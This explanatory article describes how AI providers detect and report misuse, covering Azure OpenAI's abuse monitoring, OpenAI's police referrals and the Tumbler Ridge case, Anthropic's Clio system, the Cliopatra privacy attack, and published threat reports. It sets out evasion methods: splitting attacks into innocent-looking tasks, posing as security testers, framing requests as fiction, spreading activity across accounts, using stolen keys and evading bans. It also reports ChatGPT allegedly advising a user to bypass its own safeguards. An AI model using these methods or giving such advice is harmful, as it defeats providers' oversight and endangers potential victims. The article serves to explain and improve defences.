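# How AI Providers Monitor Accounts for Abuse and Report Malicious Use

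## How a provider detects misuse by an account

A large language model is a program that answers text with text. Most people and businesses use one that runs on a provider's servers. They reach it over the internet, either in a chat window such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The text a user sends is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the completion. Since both pass through the provider's servers, the provider can look for signs that somebody is using the model for fraud, break-ins or violence. Abuse monitoring means checking how people use the models to find breaches of the provider's usage rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this, as do Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud.

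Abuse monitoring tracks what an account does over time, and the provider can close the account based on that record. It supplements safeguards that deal with one exchange at a time. A model may refuse a request for, say, working malware because of its training, and a filter, which is a separate program, may block a prompt or a completion. In either case, the user can reword the request and try again. When customers connect their own software, the provider can link their requests through the API key, a secret code that lets a program use the model and shows which account to bill.

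OpenAI explained its preference for this approach in an October 2025 threat report, a provider's published account of malicious use that it found and stopped. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quoted the company as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", where a threat actor is a person or group behind malicious activity. A single odd question rarely proves misuse, and punishing people for one would mostly affect those with an innocent reason for asking.

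### Azure OpenAI's procedure

Businesses use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Microsoft describes how it monitors the service in enough detail to trace a request through the process.

Detection starts with classifiers, programs that label prompts and completions by type of harm and severity. A customer posted an error message showing these labels under *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025). The classifier had rated the customer's test prompt "medium" for violence and "safe" for hate, self-harm and sexual content, and a separate check had found no jailbreak, meaning an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. The filter had blocked the prompt on the violence rating alone. Microsoft also uses the labels in a monitoring system that it runs in addition to the filter.

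Algorithms then look for patterns in each customer's usage. They score the usage on the frequency and severity of harmful content, the trend and urgency of the pattern, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. A large volume of severe content scores high, and so do repeated jailbreak attempts, since people seldom make those by accident.

A high score leads to review. By default, another language model reviews a sample of the flagged prompts and completions to check whether the system flagged them correctly. Microsoft employees read the flagged text when the automated reviewer's confidence is too low in a complicated case or when the automated reviewer is unavailable. They then confirm or correct the finding against written guidelines.

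If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain, or to fix the problem and stop it from recurring, but Microsoft makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse. Severe or recurring abuse can lead to suspension or termination, and so can a failure to respond.

The customer is normally a business. Microsoft explained in 2024 that its abuse monitoring analyses usage by Azure resource, which is the customer's own instance of the service, not by individual user. If a company's chatbot serves thousands of people, misuse by any of them therefore goes on the company's single record. The customer is largely responsible for identifying the individual. Microsoft offers a separate tool that ranks end users by an abuse score, but it works only if the customer sends an identifier for each user with the requests.

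The process can look less orderly to the account holder. In *Azure AI Foundry*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) described running a small batch of requests on free startup credits, getting a notice of suspicious activity, and then being unable to set up any model for days. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource, that changing settings would not lift the block, and that Le would need to appeal. Nobody in the thread established whether Le had done anything wrong. The block may have been a false positive, meaning that the system flagged harmless use as abuse.

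### What Microsoft stores, and for whom

Sources disagree about what data Azure OpenAI keeps, mainly because Microsoft changed its wording and the old version still circulates. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025) quoted the September 2024 wording, under which the service stored all prompts and generated content for up to thirty days, and noted that this wording had since disappeared. Nearly a year later, *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (Lesson, 2026) asked on the same forum how to avoid storage, and a Microsoft moderator still described retention of up to thirty days as the default.

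Microsoft's current page on data and privacy describes a narrower practice and is the better guide. When the system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and completions for review. Automated review stores none of this text. Only text meant for human review goes into a data store, which keeps each customer's material separate and stays in the geographic area the customer chose. According to the page's change log, AI review was added in November 2024, between the old wording and Simon's question. That probably explains the change, since a model can check text as it passes through, while a human reader needs a stored copy. The current page doesn't specify how many days the flagged sample is kept.

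Only authorised Microsoft employees can review material in the store, and OpenAI cannot see it. Reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. After a team manager approves the access, they look up single requests by ID number from secured workstations. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area work within that area.

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may have no right to let a supplier's staff read their files. Microsoft offers them modified abuse monitoring, an exemption that requires approval and keeps a customer's content out of the abuse logs and away from human reviewers. Microsoft limits it to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program, and some advanced models carry stricter conditions. Approved customers can confirm the exemption in the Azure portal, where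 the "ContentLogging" property is set to "false".

The exemption turns off storage and human review. Automated review of text in transit may continue, and Microsoft can still restrict a customer if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to lower the risk of further restrictions. The exemption does not cover features that store data for other reasons, such as saved conversation threads.

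Microsoft warns that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", though it does not estimate by how much. People step in when the automated review is inconclusive, so without them some abuse will probably get through, and some harmless customers will probably be flagged with nobody at Microsoft able to read the text and clear them. Customers without human review also have the most sensitive data, and their work in medicine or criminal law is perhaps more likely than most to set off a classifier.

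### Why one flag proves little

The case for judging accounts by their patterns rests on arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts with 20 chats each, and 100 of those accounts are abusive, with 10 harmful chats each. Suppose also that the provider has a very good classifier, which catches 90% of harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

The classifier flags about 900 of the 1,000 harmful chats. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 19,999,000 harmless chats, or about 20,000. A reviewer who opens a flagged chat at random therefore finds real abuse only about 4% of the time. This rate is low even though the classifier is accurate, because harmless chats outnumber harmful ones by about 20,000 to 1.

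The provider could act only on accounts with three or more flags. An abusive account would get nine flags on average, and the chance that it gets fewer than three is below one in a million. For an honest account, the chance that any particular three chats are all falsely flagged is one in a billion (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). There are 1,140 ways to pick three chats out of 20, so about one honest account in a million would reach the threshold.

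| Flags needed to act | Abusive accounts caught | Honest accounts caught | Share of caught accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 19,800 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | about 190 | 35% |
| 3 | 100 | about 1 | 99% |

The real results would be worse than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that false flags strike every honest account independently and at the same rate. Some honest users are flagged far more often because of their work. A novelist working on a thriller writes about murder every day, and a security tester whose clients pay for attacks on their own systems asks for attack code all week. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest accounts belong to such people, and that the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of their chats. About 790 of them would then reach three flags. The provider would catch nearly 900 accounts, of which only 100, or 11%, were abusive. A higher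 threshold would not help much, because these users' work would keep producing flags. To tell them apart from abusers, someone has to read the chats in context or ask the users about them.

The rule also fails against people who spread their activity across accounts. If each of the 100 abusers in the example used ten accounts and had one harmful chat on each, hardly any of those accounts would reach three flags. To find these people, a provider has to compare accounts, which is one use of Anthropic's Clio system and much of the work of providers' specialist investigators.

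### From a warning to a call to the police

OpenAI's process for ChatGPT resembles Microsoft's, except that the account usually belongs to a person. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) lists detection tools including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material). Trained staff then assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding chat and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and others outside the company.

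The mildest response is a warning. OpenAI sometimes warns users before it takes further action. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts those warnings under "suspension", so its European suspension figures are not a count of lost accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI announced steps between a warning and a ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several chats end this way. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

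A ban closes the account at once. OpenAI may extend it to the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Banning an account at one company doesn't stop the rest of an operation, so providers share their findings with others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages, and reproduces one that a scam network posted in reply to a stranger on Facebook. OpenAI can close the ChatGPT accounts, but only Facebook's owner can remove the profile. Providers typically share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as web addresses or file fingerprints, that let others recognise an attack. They report child sexual abuse material through a separate channel. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited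 Children, the American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026.

Referral to the police is the most serious step, and OpenAI takes it far less often than other measures. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, in 2025 human moderators reviewed threats to others and could alert the police if they judged the danger imminent, but OpenAI did not automatically refer users who spoke of suicide, out of respect for their privacy.

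### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

The fullest first-hand account of that decision is a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Detection and review therefore both worked up to that point, and the failure, if there was one, was in the threshold for alerting the police.

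The case for a high threshold for referring accounts to the police is strongest for raw flags. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users at hundreds of millions, very few of whom will ever attack anyone, and the rarer the thing a classifier looks for, the larger the share of its flags that are false alarms. A mistaken referral can send armed officers to a novelist's home. The case is weaker for this account, because a classifier had flagged it and people had read the conversations and judged them bad enough for a ban. The pool of accounts banned for violence must be far smaller than the pool of flags, and the share of dangerous people in it far higher, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to say how much higher.

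O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders had missed. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police released her name.

OpenAI changed some of its rules before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its referral criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to see a possible imminent risk. Under the revised criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She did not mention OpenAI re-examining accounts it had banned under the older criteria, though from what she wrote, doing so might have brought this one to the attention of the police. After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian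 police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported the company's first quarterly figure for referrals and noted that OpenAI gave no countries, outcomes or earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his prompts without ChatGPT's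 replies. The quarterly figure doesn't show whether OpenAI catches most dangerous cases or very few, or how many referrals were false alarms. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers.

More evidence may come from the courts. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. In September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). On December 3, federal judge Jaqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. *U.S. judge orders release of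 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives the release date as December 8, with conversations about weapons and explosives withheld.

The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction or hypotheticals. If the logs show that she did so before the ban, the reviewers in June 2025 may have faced the hardest case of telling a novelist from a dangerous user, because she would have been deliberately disguising her requests.

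## How Clio finds patterns of misuse without staff reading the chats

To catch abusers who spread their work across many accounts, a provider has to compare the accounts. Staff can't do this by reading the chats, because users send Claude millions of messages a day, many of them private and some distressing to read. Classifiers help only with the kinds of harm their makers anticipated.

Anthropic addresses this problem with Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which Claude summarises a large sample of chats and software groups the summaries, so that an analyst can look through topics instead of conversations. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most research about it uses the old name.

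### How a batch of spam becomes a cluster

A hypothetical spammer wants to fill junk websites with text that ranks high in search engines. The spammer opens 300 free accounts and uses a script to ask Claude from each one for search keywords about mattresses, in slightly different words. Honest businesses ask for keyword lists every day, so none of these chats breaks a rule.

Clio starts by extracting "facets", or attributes of a chat. A simple program can work out some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small, cheap model reads the chat and answers a question, such as what the user asked for overall, in at most two sentences. A typical answer for the spam batch might be "The user asked for search keywords for a mattress shop." The model can also rate how concerning each chat is from 1 to 5.

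An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions. Summaries with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so the 300 mattress requests land close together even though their wording differs.

Clio groups nearby summaries using k-means clustering, a standard method. The program places a chosen number of centre points, k, among the summaries and assigns each summary to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between summaries and their centres.

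The number of clusters, k, affects which abuse Clio finds. With 1,000,000 chats and 10,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 100 chats. A batch of 300 abusive chats would probably form its own cluster, but a batch of five would be grouped into a larger cluster of honest marketing work. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much they could do before Clio detected them.

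A larger model names each cluster, using 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside to help describe what sets the group apart. Since a run can produce thousands of clusters, Claude also sorts them into broader categories. Mattress keywords, for example, might go under search engine marketing, which would go under marketing. The analyst browses the result as a map or a tree and can colour the clusters by size, growth or classifier score, so hundreds of new requests for mattress keywords would stand out.

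Analysts have to read cluster names with some care. Clio's prompts favour names that describe harm clearly, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a name can as a result sound worse than the typical chat in the cluster. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Clio is a poor way to measure how common a kind of misuse is, though it is a good source of leads.

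### Four layers of privacy protection

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four measures protect users' privacy:

1. The model that summarises each chat has instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and other identifying information.
2. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few chats or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names the clusters has its own instruction to leave out private information.
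4. Another model audits each cluster's description on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the descriptions that fail.

The auditor counts a detail as private even if it only points to a small group, such as a 15-person business. Tamkin and colleagues accept that any one layer can fail and rely on the others to catch what it misses. That works best if the layers fail for different reasons, but three of the four are language models following instructions, so a chat that gets past one may well get past the other two.

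### What the tests measured

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. But the researchers gave Clio the list of 20 topics for the final sorting, so the test doesn't show that it can discover a kind of abuse nobody expected. The test chats were also tidier than real ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai chats cover several topics, and Clio puts each chat in only one cluster.

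Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. This figure is more relevant to abuse monitoring, but it may be too low because Claude was reluctant to write such chats and some of the topics overlapped. When reviewers checked 100 real chats that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, they found 98% of the summaries accurate.

In a privacy test on 5,000 real chats, about 10% of the chats contained private information. About 1.5% of the first summaries did, and none of the cluster descriptions did. However, a model made these judgments. It had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples, but the private details in those were fictional and planted by the researchers. The 5,000 chats also produced far fewer clusters than chats, so the test can't rule out occasional leaks when Clio processes millions. Nobody in the test tried to make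 Clio leak private information.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 chats costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per chat. This assumes an average chat of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Almost all of the money goes on reading the chats, so longer chats cost more. A coding session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents at the same prices, some fifty times as much as an average chat. The estimate excludes the cost of staff who follow up on suspicious clusters.

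### What Anthropic found with it

The mattress example resembles a real case from late September 2024, described in *Clio* (2024), the announcement Anthropic published with the paper. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their text enough to evade software that looks for matching text. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it removed, or how many similar networks it later found by other means.

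Anthropic also uses Clio to look for unexpected problems at risky moments. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of chats that used this ability. The safety team adjusted its safeguards and took action against some accounts, though the paper gives no details of the misuse. Before the US elections that November, Claude picked out chats about US politics and Clio clustered them. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. The accounts that Anthropic removed were mostly doing ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. These findings are weak evidence against large-scale election manipulation through Claude, since Clio can't prove that something is absent.

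The third use is checking the classifiers. Across 500,000 chats, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each cluster's chats with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The disagreements were more useful, because they showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their résumés, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. Like the novelist and the security tester, these users would suffer under a rule that only counts flags.

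The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the chats in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 chats, so some of the apparent classifier errors are probably Claude's mistakes. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got anything harmful, since the model may have refused.

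### From an anonymous cluster to a ban

Cluster descriptions contain no names, but Anthropic was able to ban the spam accounts because it runs a different version of Clio for safety work. That version skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and Anthropic can link its results back to individual accounts. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic's help page for customers, also discloses this link.

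The raw chats stay in a restricted environment, and most employees see only the clusters. A small number of authorised staff can open the individual records behind a cluster. Clio lets staff find a suspicious cluster without reading chats, but designated members of the Trust and Safety team then read some before deciding whether to remove the accounts. When the paper came out, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster, since even a cluster full of spam could include a legitimate seller.

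Anthropic's published research with Clio left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it includes some API traffic but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and completions after processing.

Clio is also of little use against a lone offender. One person planning an attack, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, doesn't create a pattern across many chats, and that person's chats would probably end up in a larger cluster about something else. Finding such a person still depends on classifiers and human reviewers.

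### The Cliopatra attack

Only a few employees see the safety results, but Anthropic publishes some of its research results. In March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, showed in *Cliopatra* that summaries like Clio's could reveal what a particular person had told a chatbot. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system. As targets, they invented 100 medical chats and mixed them with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

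The attacker in their experiment tries to learn the target's disease. The attacker already knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, as a friend or colleague might, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also needs to know roughly how Clio is set up, add chats through their own accounts, and see the resulting summaries. When the attacker knew one symptom, guessing without Clio gave the right disease for 22% of targets.

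The researchers also tested a cautious attacker, who names a disease only when a summary reveals it. This attacker was almost always right, but the share of summaries that revealed a disease varied widely.

| Models running Clio | Symptoms known | Other chats in the sample | Targets whose disease the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
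| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

The widely quoted 65% comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so 17% is a better guide to its own system. An attacker who also guessed when unsure, and used a language model to interpret the summaries, reached 39% against Claude. In a set of 100,000 chats, the attack exposed two targets out of 100. That is a low rate, but Clio is supposed to protect everyone in the data, and the attacker would know those two answers were correct.

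The privacy auditor did not help. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main runs and tested it separately on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anyone. Those details don't identify the target to a stranger, but a colleague who already knows the target's age and symptoms can work out whom the description is about, and the auditor cannot determine who will read it.

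Clio's prompts never list illnesses among the details to remove, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's privacy claims are much broader than that list. They also extracted API keys, which are private by any definition, from 56 of 100 invented coding chats. However, the user in those chats had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made the attack easier.

On the blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines called the attack "a new and clever take on an old attack". Minimum group sizes are measured in accounts, and one person can open many, which is a long-known weakness.

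Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. According to them, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and was looking into better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt this will be enough, because filters will always miss something and an attacker can disguise the leak.

### Outside researchers and an outside audit

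Anthropic then shared Clio's results with outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 chats from April and May 2026. The groups received only clusters and counts, and Anthropic's staff checked every cluster first. The staff altered or removed fewer than 5% of clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. When clusters revealed other misuse, Anthropic usually left them in and passed the aggregated data to its safety team.

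Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. They had two weeks, the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

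The audit did not test the Cliopatra attack. The specialists received finished clusters, so they could not plant chats beforehand. Anthropic instead argued that the effort of planting chats would be "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider wouldn't know a study's questions or dates until it was over, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and then get past human reviewers.

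Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design before it runs. They add that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of chats. Anthropic's analysis covers an outsider who plants chats and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a researcher who plants chats.

They are right about the gap, but random sampling is a stronger defence than their experiment suggests, because the experiment guaranteed that every target chat was in the data. If a study drew 250,000 chats from, say, 100 million, a given chat would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. The attacker would also have to plant 400 times as many chats to get the same number into the sample. An attack on a single study would therefore fail against most victims. The risk grows as Anthropic runs more studies and more people know about them in advance.

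### What a mathematical guarantee would add

Differential privacy puts a provable limit on what published results can reveal about any one chat. It adds random noise to the analysis so that the results would be nearly as likely if that chat were missing. Adding or removing one chat can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where epsilon (ε) is a number that sets the limit, apart from a tiny allowance for failure in some versions. An ε of 0.04 allows a change of about 4%, while an ε of 25 allows a factor of 72 billion, which guarantees almost nothing.

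*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds noise to the clustering and to keyword counts, and a model then writes each description from the keywords, without seeing the chats. The results became less detailed as the researchers tightened the privacy setting. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that the system captured fell from 72% to 8%. The guarantee also applies to each chat rather than each person, so someone who discusses an illness in twenty chats gets weaker protection.

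Cliopatra tested its attack on Urania, and Kairouz worked on both papers. Even at an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. At an ε of 50, they were right every time with Qwen.

Much stronger privacy settings can work on large samples. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million Google Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They kept ε at or below 0.04 and got about 800 clusters, though the noise ruled out precise comparisons on some measures.

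That study looked at popular uses. Misuse is a harder case because abusive groups are often small, and noise hides small groups first. A safety team also has to trace a cluster to particular accounts, a connection that differential privacy is designed to hide. The method could make Anthropic's published research safer, but it could not replace the version of Clio that leads to bans.

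## Published cases of misuse and what they show about effectiveness

A classifier's flag or an unusual cluster in Clio only gives a provider a place to start investigating. At Anthropic, a Threat Intelligence team takes over the serious cases, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its steps. The team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. Investigators review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how, and attribute it to a person or group where the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve classifiers and other safeguards, and sometimes share the findings with governments, other companies or the public.

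Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write scripts and posts for a local radio station. The station broadcast pro-Russian, anti-French material every day. Anthropic investigated only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Its investigators linked the user to a Russian influence organisation, removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour.

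OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It published seven more case studies in February 2026, then shorter reports in June, August and October, each on one or two influence campaigns. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The September report covers nine months of activity, ranging from hacking and fraud to weapons development.

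### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had apparently launched without ChatGPT's help. The user also described colleagues trying DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers without any provider seeing the prompts.

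OpenAI could see only what this one person typed or pasted into ChatGPT, so its investigators searched social media for a hashtag mentioned in the progress report. They found it on several platforms, mostly on posts that hardly anyone had seen. One YouTube channel's videos had at most four views each. The user claimed that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm all of the user's claims.

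The refusal does not seem to have hindered the campaign much. An immediate ban might not have hindered it much more, and OpenAI would then have missed the progress report. Providers face this trade-off in any long investigation, because leaving an account open lets them see what the operators are doing but also lets the operators keep using it to do harm.

### When the account holder is the victim

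A ban works best when the account belongs to the abuser, but a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' accounts. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected login credentials that were exposed online, used them to get into the customers' AI services, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content. Some of the buyers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the number of harmful images in the thousands and alleges that members of the group also targeted other companies' AI services.

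Azure's abuse monitoring would count misuse like this against the customer. Suspending the customer would stop the images, but it would also cut off a business whose only mistake was leaking a key. The complaint also lists three people who used the stolen access but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Nothing in their prompts should trigger a classifier, so a provider would need other signs to catch them, such as requests from an unfamiliar place or a sudden jump in volume.

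Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a judge allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. By February 2025 it had named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing criminal referrals. Suspected members began blaming one another, and some people on the group's channels published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft sees this reaction as proof that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent. The reaction does show that the lawsuit unsettled the group, but Anthropic's later cases suggest that the trade in stolen AI access continued.

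### The espionage campaign and the demand for evidence

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

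The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. Checking one exchange at a time works poorly against this method. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the campaign was under way. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

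Some security specialists complained that outsiders could not check this account. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and so nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for going public but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude sometimes invented results, such as stolen passwords that did not work, but it had not said how often this happened.

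Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations it had agreements with. He also said people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

The September 2026 report partly answers Beaumont because it includes indicators for several cases, such as the attackers' internet addresses, web domains and Telegram groups. There is also some outside support for its account of Russian spies attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had written about in July. This kind of evidence can confirm that an attack happened, but not how much of the work Claude did, because Anthropic holds the chats.

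### Three weeks on a stolen key

The same report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. They took API keys for AI services from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. In a separate case, a politically motivated hacker spent a month attacking European political parties and media using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker switched between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Anthropic says that thieves took the keys from its customers and did not breach its own systems.

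The attackers used the key for three weeks, but that is only a rough guide to how long detection took. Anthropic may have noticed earlier and investigated, or the owner may have cancelled the key. Three weeks is still a long time compared with how quickly the attacks happened. In one break-in, the criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Monitoring that needs days to confirm a pattern will rarely protect the first victim, though it can reduce the total number.

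### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The sample leaves out some accounts banned for such activity, because the researchers chose ones where Anthropic knew enough about the users' actions to match those actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

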